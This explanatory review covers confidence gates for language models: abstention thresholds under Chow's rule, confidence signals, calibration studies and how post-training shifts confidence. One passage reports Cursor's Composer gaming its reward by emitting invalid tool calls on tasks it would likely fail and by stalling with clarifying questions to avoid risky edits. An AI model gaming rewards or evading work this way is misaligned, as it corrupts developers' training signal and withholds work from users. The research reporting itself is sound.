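# Training a language model with its own confidence gate in the loop

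## What is a confidence gate, and how does it get into training?

A confidence gate is a rule for handling a model's answer based on how confident the model appears to be. The system compares a confidence signal with a threshold and sends the answer to the user if the signal is above it. Otherwise, the system abstains, for example by replying "I don't know", or escalates the question to a person, a stronger model or a second round of reasoning. Developers use gates because language models give wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and checking every answer by hand would cost too much.

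Some developers also use a gate, or the signal it is based on, while training a model. The gate may select the training examples, or the signal may serve as the reward. The model then changes in response to the signal that is supposed to flag its mistakes, and whether the signal still flags them after training is an open question in each case.

### Signal, threshold, action

In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) trace the idea of a confidence gate to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. They sort gates by how closely each gate is tied to the model that makes the predictions.

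Some gates are separate from the model and use only the input. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, seems to have had one in 2022. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe it as a small statistical model that computed a score from eleven features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion when the score was below 15%.

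Other gates use something the model produces. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate to a judge model, which picks the better of two replies to a question. The judge first gives a one-token verdict, A or B. The signal is the gap between the log-probabilities of the two tokens. If the gap is 5 or more (odds of roughly 150 to 1), the verdict stands. Otherwise the judge writes a short reflection and gives a second verdict. Averaged over three benchmarks, accuracy was 76.8% with one-token verdicts, 82.9% with compulsory reflection and 81.1% with the gate. The gate therefore kept about 70% of the gain from reflection while skipping it on the easy cases.

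A gate can also be part of the model, when the model can output "I don't know" as an answer. There is then no separate threshold to inspect, and any training that changes the model's answers can also change the gate.

CAMEL's signal is a form of internal confidence, which is read from token probabilities or from activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output). A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as likely error, from the activations. A gate can also use stated confidence, the number or phrase the model uses to describe its own certainty, or agreement among samples, the share of repeated answers to one question that match. Any of these signals may miss inputs unlike anything in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish these novel inputs from ambiguous ones, which are familiar but do not determine the answer, and note that most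 classifiers produce a confidence suited only to ambiguous inputs.

### What a mistake costs

Where the threshold belongs depends on the price of an error. Suppose a right answer pays 1 point, abstaining pays 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the chance of being right is p, answering pays p − (1 − p)L on average. That is better than abstaining when

p > L / (1 + L).

This is Chow's rule. If a mistake costs as much as a right answer earns (L = 1), the threshold is 50%. At L = 3 it is 75%, and at L = 9 it is 90%. If mistakes cost nothing, the threshold falls to zero and a guess is always worth making. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, hold this last case responsible for much of the bluffing that survives training: of ten popular benchmarks they looked at, nine grade answers as simply right or wrong and give nothing for abstaining. They propose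 to print a threshold t in the question itself and to charge t/(1 − t) for a mistake, which is Chow's rule solved for L. (They give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula yields 3.)

As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the gate only has to put p on the correct side of the threshold, so the signal doesn't need to estimate p exactly. With a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true chance is 88% or 96%.

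Escalation changes the calculation because the alternative to answering now earns points. If a check deducts k points and always produces the right answer, escalating scores 1 − k, and the threshold rises to 1 − k/(1 + L). With L = 3 and k = 0.2, the model should answer alone only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. Real checkers also make mistakes, which would lower the threshold.

### A thousand answers before training

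Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 600 of them correctly, and its gate passes 480 of the correct answers and 120 of the wrong ones. Coverage, the share of answers that pass, is 60%. The error rate among passed answers is 20% (120 of 600), compared with 40% without the gate. The 120 wrong answers that pass are confident errors. The gate also withholds 120 correct answers along with 280 wrong ones.

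Whether the gate helps depends again on L. At L = 1 the gated system scores 480 − 120 = 360 points, and the ungated one 600 − 400 = 200. At L = 3 the scores are 120 and −600. But on a benchmark that doesn't penalize errors, the gated system scores lower, 480 to 600. A stricter threshold would usually lower both the error rate and the coverage, so a low error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers the gate let through.

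Judging the signal itself requires the confidence scores. A signal is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often the answers are right, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a signal falls short of this. The answers are sorted into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between a bin's average confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by bin size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

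Discrimination, a separate property, is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. AUROC is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

Here are three signals that the model in the example might have had.

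| Confidence in the 1,000 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on the 600 passed, 30% on the 400 withheld | 0.06 | 0.186 | 0.75 |
| 80% on the 600 passed, 30% on the 400 withheld | 0 | 0.180 | 0.75 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

The signal in the last row is perfectly calibrated but useless to a gate, which could only pass everything or nothing. The signals in the first two rows rank the answers identically, and a threshold of 50% would pass the same 600 answers under either. But they give different results under Chow's rule, which sets the threshold at 6/7, or about 86%, if a mistake loses 6 points. With the overconfident signal in the first row, the gate still passes all 600 answers and scores 480 − 720 = −240, whereas abstaining on everything would have scored 0. The gate withholds those answers when it uses the calibrated signal in the second row.

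Training can damage a gate in ways that need different repairs. If training inflates all the confidence scores but keeps their order, a developer can use fresh labelled answers to choose a new threshold. But no threshold will restore the old tradeoff between errors and coverage if training scrambles the order.

### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model example answers and raises the probability of each token in them. It does this in the same way whether an answer is right or wrong.

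In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, produces its own answers, and training makes those with high reward more likely. When a program can compute the reward, by comparing a result with an answer key or running a test, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common RLVR algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to one question. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) explains that GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own. If one answer in eight is right and gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the average is 0.125, so the right answer scores +0.875 and each wrong one −0.125. (Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation.) If all eight get the same reward, the question doesn't make any of them more or less likely.

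Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a fixed reference copy of the model, and needs no separate reward model.

Training is on-policy when the answers come from the current version of the model, and off-policy when they come from an older version or another model. GRPO normally runs on-policy or close to it, and DPO on a stored set of pairs is off-policy. Confidence scores stored with off-policy data describe the model that wrote the answers, which may not resemble the model being trained.

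Many reinforcement-learning runs also include a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model. Zhu and colleagues maximise

E[R] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference),

where R is +1 for a correct final verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and β sets the strength of the charge. The penalty limits how far the policy drifts. It contains no information about which answers are true.

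### How the gate gets in

CAMEL, for example, does not use its gate during training. Zhu and colleagues force the first verdict to be A in one copy of each example and B in another, and they reward only the final verdict, so the model gets no reward for appearing confident. After training, the gate uses the margin on the first verdict. Since the same weights produce both verdicts, training may still shift that margin, and the threshold may need to be set again.

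The confidence signal can also be the reward itself. A developer with no answer key may reward the model for answers it gives high probability, or for answers that its own samples agree on. Adding a confidence term to an ordinary reward for correctness is a weaker form of this.

A gate can also filter the training data. The developer collects the model's answers, keeps those that pass the gate, and fine-tunes the model on them. In the example above, a fifth of these training targets would be wrong.

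Alternatively, the developer can reward abstention. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" b, the best policy is to answer when p exceeds b, so training on this reward builds the gate into the model. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) describes a related design for AI agents' memory, in which a small router judges whether the available evidence is enough or the system should escalate. The router first learns to copy GPT-5's decisions through SFT. GRPO then trains it on a trade-off between accuracy and cost that discourages needless escalation.

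A gate can also enter training less visibly, through review. Suppose reviewers see only the answers that fall below the threshold, and their corrections become the next round of training data. Confident errors then never reach a reviewer, so the model gets no correction for the mistakes the gate misses. *Agentic Routing* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a router that picks a model for each step of an agent's work. Each version of the router learns from records that earlier versions gathered, and those records lack the outcomes of options they didn't choose. The design fills some of these gaps through exploration, which means trying options the router would otherwise have passed over.

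Finally, a developer can use a gate's results to decide which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to keep. This doesn't train the weights on a reward, but picking the best of many candidates still favours whatever raises the score. GitHub trains dozens of candidates a month for Copilot's edit suggestions and tests the most promising on a small share of users, comparing how often people accept or hide the suggestions. Over one summer, nearly thirty candidates failed before a new model replaced the old one.

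### Loops in running products

OpenAI, GitHub and Cursor, the maker of a code editor, have spoken publicly about products that learn from their own gating or routing decisions. Other companies may run such loops without describing them.

OpenAI has said the least. Its *GPT-5 system card* describes a router that sent each ChatGPT question either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model. The card's one sentence on training says that the router learned continuously from signals that included users switching models, preference rates for responses and measured correctness. It does not explain how OpenAI weighed these signals or updated the router. The router also judged the question, not the confidence of a finished answer. In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for users on the free and Go plans, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model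 to Cut Back on Costs*, though The Decoder reported that Plus and Pro subscribers kept it. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* tells users to choose a thinking level themselves. Automatic extra thinking remains as a setting for business workspaces, but OpenAI does not say there whether usage signals still train it.

Cursor gives a far more useful account of its Tab model, which proposes a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues put the threshold into the reward instead of using a separate filter like Copilot's. In their simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for a suggestion is positive exactly when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, which is Chow's rule with L = 1/3. They leave the rest to the optimiser, presuming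 that the model forms some internal estimate of that chance. Their method needs on-policy data, so each new checkpoint has to go out to users before the next training step. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the suggestions removed were ones they would have rejected. This is good evidence that a gate improved inside a training loop, though acceptance is not the same as correctness, since a programmer can accept a faulty edit. GitHub's figures for its May release, which followed complaints about too many suggestions, were similar, with 18.8% fewer suggestions shown and a 23.2% higher acceptance rate. GitHub had added training examples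 in which the right action was no edit and had also tuned its thresholds, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the model.

Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks, with a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report two ways the model learned to avoid penalties. At first, the team discarded every example with an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to emit invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer then began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalize code it hadn't written. Cursor saw the share of responses with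 edits fall steeply and changed the reward to stop the decline. In terms of Chow's rule, both behaviors are abstentions that the designers had not meant to offer, each with a reward of at least zero on any task, however easy.

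## Do a model's words, probabilities and activations show the same confidence?

Cursor's reward for its Tab model works only if the model estimates whether a user will accept an edit. A gate outside the model needs a similar estimate in a form it can use. Developers can get one in five main ways, and the results can differ sharply for the same answer.

### Five ways to measure confidence

The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed each model a question and its own earlier answer, then asked it to rate its confidence by picking one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). Other researchers ask for a number, either in the same reply as the answer or afterwards. Asking requires no access to the model's internals and at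 most one extra call.

Token probability comes from the model's output distribution. For a multiple-choice question, the developer takes the probability of the chosen option's token at the point where the model answers. These probabilities are usually too high. Kumaran and colleagues corrected them by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They chose the constant that minimised calibration error on a separate set of questions. It was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek 671B, whose raw probabilities were far too high. Free-text answers are harder to score this way because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

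The developer measures the probability of "True", or P(True), by showing the model its finished answer, asking whether it is correct, and reading the probability of the option that means "true". *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) asks this in a fresh chat, with the two options in both orders. Averaging the two results cancels out any preference for one letter.

Agreement among samples is a coarse signal. With three extra samples, the share that match the original answer can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which leaves many answers tied. Each sample also takes as much compute as a full answer.

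A probe estimates confidence from a model's activations, without using its output. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had models answer each question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression that discourages large weights) to predict that share from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The fitted weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe scores a new question by how far its activations lie along that direction. Building a probe requires labelled answers and access to the model's activations.

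### Do models act on their confidence?

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence affects what it does. They turned SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, into a multiple-choice test with one right answer and three wrong ones of varying plausibility. Their experiment had four phases and used GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, none of them reasoning models. They also tried Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time.

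In the first phase, each model answered 1,000 questions with no option to abstain, and the researchers recorded its token probability and stated confidence. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. In the second phase, the researchers added abstaining as a fifth option to the same questions and warned the models that some might have no correct option, though every question had one. GPT-4o then got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%.

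GPT-4o abstained most often on questions where its confidence, measured by token probability, had been low. A drop of 10 percentage points in confidence raised the chance of abstention by about 12 points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%, though the coefficients they publish for a statistical model that uses only confidence give 56%. Their estimates for the other language models range from 38% for Gemma to 74% for DeepSeek.

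GPT-4o's own choice of when to answer wasn't a very selective gate. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. Per 1,000 questions, the option to abstain removed 337 right answers and 229 wrong ones, so it raised the total score only if a wrong answer lost more than about 1.5 times the points a right answer gained.

Because a correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't prove that one causes the other, the researchers changed the activations directly in the third phase, which they could do only in Gemma. From the questions Gemma had answered correctly, they took 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it barely did. They subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first to get a "high-confidence" vector. They then used a technique called activation steering, adding or subtracting this vector while Gemma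 answered 500 other questions.

At the strongest settings, steering cut abstention from about 28% to 7.0% in one direction and raised it to 66.5% in the other. Accuracy on the answered questions was 53.7% at the lowest abstention rate and 59.2% at the highest. By these figures, about half of the extra answers produced by steering were correct, so abstention had been suppressing many correct answers as well as errors in Gemma's output.

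The researchers' statistical analysis of how the steering worked attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that links confidence to abstention. The larger figure is less informative than it looks, because Gemma picked whichever option had the highest probability, so a shift of probability away from abstention is almost the same thing as abstaining less. The vector also came from questions that differed in exactly this respect. The experiment establishes that a direction in Gemma's activations controls abstention, but it is less clear whether that direction represents belief in an answer or only willingness to give it.

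### Confidence as readiness to commit

The same doubt applies to stated confidence. In all four models, stated confidence was worse than token probability at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and the two measures were only moderately correlated.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
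| DeepSeek 671B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

Yet when Kumaran and colleagues added stated confidence to a regression that already contained token probability, the regression predicted abstention better in every model. Adding token probability to a regression that contained stated confidence also improved it. The result held after they recalibrated stated confidence by mapping each of the ten phrases to its observed accuracy. This cut the calibration error from 0.16–0.27 to 0.03 or less but couldn't improve how stated confidence ranked the answers. Stated confidence evidently carried information about whether the model would abstain that had little to do with whether it was right.

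Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested two Gemma models, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B on two question sets. Each model answered and rated its confidence before learning that it could either commit to the answer or abstain. Kumaran then compared how well stated confidence and token probability predicted that decision with how well they predicted correctness. For confidence stated in phrases, the AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for the decision than for correctness, depending on the model and question set. For token probability, the difference was close to zero or negative in seven of the eight cases.

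A difference like this could arise even if stated confidence were an honest estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is low, that confidence will predict its abstentions better than it predicts whether its answers are correct. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The test uses token probability as a proxy for the model's evidence about correctness, which seems reasonable here because stated confidence explained very little about correctness that token probability had missed. In four reasoning models, too, stated confidence was linked more strongly to commitment than to correctness. Kumaran regards stated confidence as a report of readiness to commit.

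*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) partly explains where a model's stated confidence comes from. The model seems to form its confidence just after it has written the answer, store it in the activations there, and retrieve it when a prompt asks for a rating. Steering at the token that produces the answer did not change the rating. This supports the idea that the rating depends on how well the finished answer seems to fit the question, and isn't just a copy of the token probabilities.

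### Evidence that the signals are separate

The link between stated confidence and token probability is also weak outside SimpleQA. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, measured it in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks, with stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. The average correlation across individual answers was 0.135. It rose to 0.48 when they compared averages for each combination of model, task and prompt. Such averages can therefore look reassuring even when the scores for individual answers are of little use for deciding which ones a gate should stop.

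Much of the mismatch between stated confidence and token probability came from scores bunching together. A model that gives nearly every answer an 8 or a 10 can't convey small differences in certainty. Models with more varied scores tended to show a stronger correlation, but their scores were also further from the token probabilities in absolute terms. Criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks in the prompt all raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token probability. An instruction to report the internal probabilities made no significant difference. Since token probabilities are themselves imperfect, a low correlation doesn't show which signal is wrong. The effect of the remarks is stronger evidence that the stated scores are unreliable, because a compliment gives the model no information about whether its answer is correct.

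Miao and Ungar looked for the cause in the activations of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, their probe's score had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly. They then trained a second probe to predict stated confidence. The cosine between the two probes' directions, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model has the information it needs for an accurate rating but does not use it.

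A cosine near zero is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it may seem, because random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Two probes with perpendicular weights can also produce correlated scores, since activations are correlated with one another. Miao and Ungar also computed the directions more simply, by subtracting the average activations for low-scoring questions from the average for high-scoring ones. The cosine between these directions was up to +0.26 when the model rated its chances without solving the problem, and as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated itself in one reply.

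Their steering results are more direct evidence that a model's stated confidence can change independently of its basis. With a prompt that asked only for a rating, adding the stated-confidence direction raised Mistral's average confidence on a set of mathematics problems from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. The model wasn't solving the problems during these runs, so its competence hadn't changed.

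Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence ratings to particular parts of the network in two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. They took wrong answers that the model had rated highly, replaced each with the correct answer, and asked for the rating again. They analysed only the cases in which this lowered the model's confidence. They then searched for the components responsible for the difference, which they measured as the model's preference for high numbers over low ones just before it gave its rating.

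The search found a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, that was largely the same across three question sets. Cutting 3,000 of the network's more than 500,000 possible connections removed 74–79% of the preference for high numbers. In further tests, the circuit responded to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it was correct. Steering against ten of the circuit's components lowered the calibration error of Qwen's ratings on one question set from 0.492 to 0.111.

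This is good causal evidence about what inflates the ratings, at least in two small models. It doesn't show that the steered ratings would make a better gate, because lowering all the ratings alike can reduce calibration error without ranking the answers any better.

### Where asking works well

In one small study, a model's stated confidence was an excellent signal of whether its answer was correct. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Each model gave an answer and a confidence in one reply. The researchers also collected a version of P(True), which the model reported as a number in a second call, and measured the agreement of three further samples.

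| Signal | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Reported P(True) | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement of three samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Agreement did poorly because the samples repeated the same misconceptions. All three extra samples matched the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

Those error counts limit what the study can establish. Each of DeepSeek's nine errors accounts for a ninth of its AUROC. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.91 to 1.0 for DeepSeek's stated confidence and 0.63 to 0.90 for agreement. So it is fair to conclude that stated confidence ranked answers well on questions of this kind, and probably better than agreement among three samples did. The study doesn't establish whether P(True) is better than stated confidence, and the two models gave opposite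 results. It also provides little evidence about rare failures. Even if a gate had stopped all nine errors, it might still let through as many as 28% of such errors in the long run.

The labels are another source of uncertainty. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that the automatic grader had marked wrong. They reclassified seven as correct and dropped one disputed question, leaving 99. They don't describe a similar check of the answers marked right, so the review could only lower the error count. It was still worth doing, because a correct answer mislabeled as wrong can look like a confident error.

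These results may be so much better than those from the abstention experiments because the models were newer, wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list of plausible options, and were right more than 90% of the time. The results were good even when models gave their answer and confidence in a single reply, which suggests that the conflict Miao and Ungar found in small models doesn't make this format useless in stronger ones.

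Recent models' stated confidence is not always so informative. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) tested confidence signals that need only a model's text, mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stated confidence added information in only six of 18 combinations of benchmark and models once they had accounted for two other signals. One estimated whether the right answer was among the candidates, and the other measured how closely the text of the reasoning approached one of the candidates. On multiple-choice questions, the three signals together had a median AUROC of 0.78 with four samples, compared with 0.71 for the agreement of eight samples.

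Even imperfect confidence ratings can be useful for weighting votes among a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano and took a vote. Accuracy was 73.1% with equal votes and 78.3% when each vote was weighted by its stated confidence.

### Do models obey a stated threshold?

Instead of choosing a signal, a developer could tell the model when to abstain, as Kalai and colleagues propose. In the fourth phase of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, for values of T from 0 to 100. GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, but far too often. Moon points out that it abstained on 47% of the questions when T was only 10. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer once T reached about 46.

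The same instruction had little effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until T reached 80. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the instruction and kept the one that made Gemma abstain most at T = 100. With that prompt, its abstentions followed the threshold more closely. Gemma's later results use this selected prompt, so a developer who writes only one prompt may not see the same behavior.

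Moon tested the effects of the threshold and the wording separately on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Making the threshold stricter, from 50% to 90%, barely changed abstention when that line was included (−0.8 percentage points) and reduced it by 5.5 points when it wasn't.

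Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Moon also showed the models one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, stated a threshold, and asked whether to give the answer. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on a smaller test. Yet when they had to judge their own answers without being told the probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

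Larger models respond more to the confidence threshold. In a case study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than they would have by never answering.

Moon then used labelled answers to convert P(True) to a probability, and had a program outside the model compare it with the threshold. Coverage now fell as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. This clearly beat asking the models to abstain at the 50% threshold, but at 75% the difference was too small to show which method was better. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of factual questions, the gate did worse at a 75% threshold than never answering.

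### Which signal should a gate read?

Token probabilities are the best-supported choice when they are available and the answers are short. They ranked answers better than stated confidence did in both abstention studies, although many confident errors still get through at an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.75. They suit reasoning models less well, because the reasoning has usually determined which token comes next by the time the model writes its final answer.

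If only text is available, stated confidence is easy to collect and sometimes very good, but the developer has to test it on labelled questions like those the gate will handle. Zhang and colleagues advise against using it for fine-grained decisions when the scores cluster near the top of the scale. After testing, the developer should keep the prompt that asks for the rating fixed, because rewording it can change the scores. When Meyer and colleagues reworded their prompt without changing its meaning, the scores for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

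Probes have given mixed results. Miao and Ungar's tracked accuracy closely, but a probe that Kumaran and colleagues trained on Gemma's activations just before the answer reached an AUROC of only 0.59 for correctness. The tasks were different. Predicting how often a model gets a question right mostly requires estimating the question's difficulty, while a gate has to predict whether one particular answer is correct.

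Using two signals can help if they fail on different answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest flagging answers with high stated confidence but low token probability. A gate could send these answers for checking. Averaging signals is less promising, since Meyer and colleagues found no reliable benefit from averaging stated confidence with agreement.

The choice of confidence signal also matters when the gate selects answers for training. A gate that reads stated confidence may mostly pass answers the model would endorse. With an AUROC near 0.55, as GPT-4o had on SimpleQA, those answers would be only slightly more accurate than the rejected ones, and fine-tuning on them would reinforce many of the model's mistakes.

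## What does ordinary post-training do to confidence?

Most models that developers put behind a gate have already been through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and, increasingly, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These stages change a model's confidence even without a gate. An experiment that puts a gate in the training loop therefore needs a control run from the same checkpoint, with the same questions and number of steps but no gate. Otherwise, researchers may blame the gate for damage that ordinary training would have done.

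### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours certainty

By Chow's rule, a model rewarded 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one should always guess. This reward also pushes the model to make the same guess every time. Suppose a model can't tell certain questions apart, and answer A is right for 40% of them, B for 35% and C for 25%. If the model gives the three answers with those probabilities, its token probabilities are perfectly calibrated, and its expected reward is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345. If it always answers A, its expected reward is 0.40, so the best policy gives A a probability of 100%, though A is right only 40% of the time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that in practice, too, this kind of training can produce policies that put much of their probability on a single output.

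A KL penalty reduces the effect. If the reference model is the calibrated one, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(p/β), where p is the answer's chance of being right, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Answer A then gets 60% if β is 0.1, and almost 100% if β is 0.001. Real training runs stop well short of the optimum, so the calculation only shows the direction in which the reward shifts the probabilities.

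Ma, Wen and colleagues argue more generally in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) that the gradients for raising accuracy conflict with those for lowering calibration error. In the example, the conflict affects only the probabilities that produce the answer. A model that always answers A could still state a confidence of 40%, but a reward for correctness alone doesn't encourage this.

### Reward models that prefer assured answers

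When no program can check the answers, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two replies a person would prefer, and use its score as the reward. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether stated confidence alone changes the score. They took about 3,000 pairs of replies, each with a better and a worse one, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9". When two copies of the same reply differed only in this number, a reward model called ArmoRM scored the high-confidence copy higher for 97% of the better replies and 87% of the worse ones. When the worse reply had a high number and the better one had a low number, ArmoRM scored the worse reply higher 59% of the time, compared with 8% without numbers.

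They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and measured stated confidence on six question sets with two styles of prompt, giving 24 comparisons. The results for ordinary PPO were mixed, although they describe it as harming calibration. Calibration error rose in 11 comparisons and fell in 13. The harm was clearer when some training prompts asked for a confidence score, so that the biased reward model was scoring replies that contained one. Calibration error was then higher than before PPO in 15 comparisons and lower in eight. When Llama answered without reasoning first, the AUROC of its stated confidence was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six question sets, which makes it useless to a gate.

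Leng and colleagues also fine-tuned the reward model to prefer high confidence scores on better replies and low scores on worse ones. Compared with ordinary PPO, this lowered calibration error in 23 of the 24 comparisons but raised AUROC in only 13. It mostly corrected the general level of confidence and did little to improve the ranking of answers by confidence.

Newer reward models still have the bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, four of them among the best available, on answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same wrong answer with it. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

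Fein and colleagues reduced this bias by removing the direction in the reward model's activations that separates hedged from direct answers. The technique was less reliable for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. They did not train a language model on the corrected rewards, so it isn't known whether doing so would make the model's confidence more accurate.

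The preference for confident-sounding answers probably starts with human raters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that they mark down expressions of uncertainty and notice fewer factual errors in assertive text. The hedging that remains after post-training is a poor indicator of whether an answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and unprompted hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

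### Does the training objective determine reliability?

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared SFT, GRPO and DPO by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with each method for 1,600 steps on the same 35,000 examples. They then tested the resulting models on seven tasks. For the four classification tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. The other three tasks were school mathematics and trivia, with and without retrieved documents, and for these they used a version of P(True) with the options "Yes" and "No".

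| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

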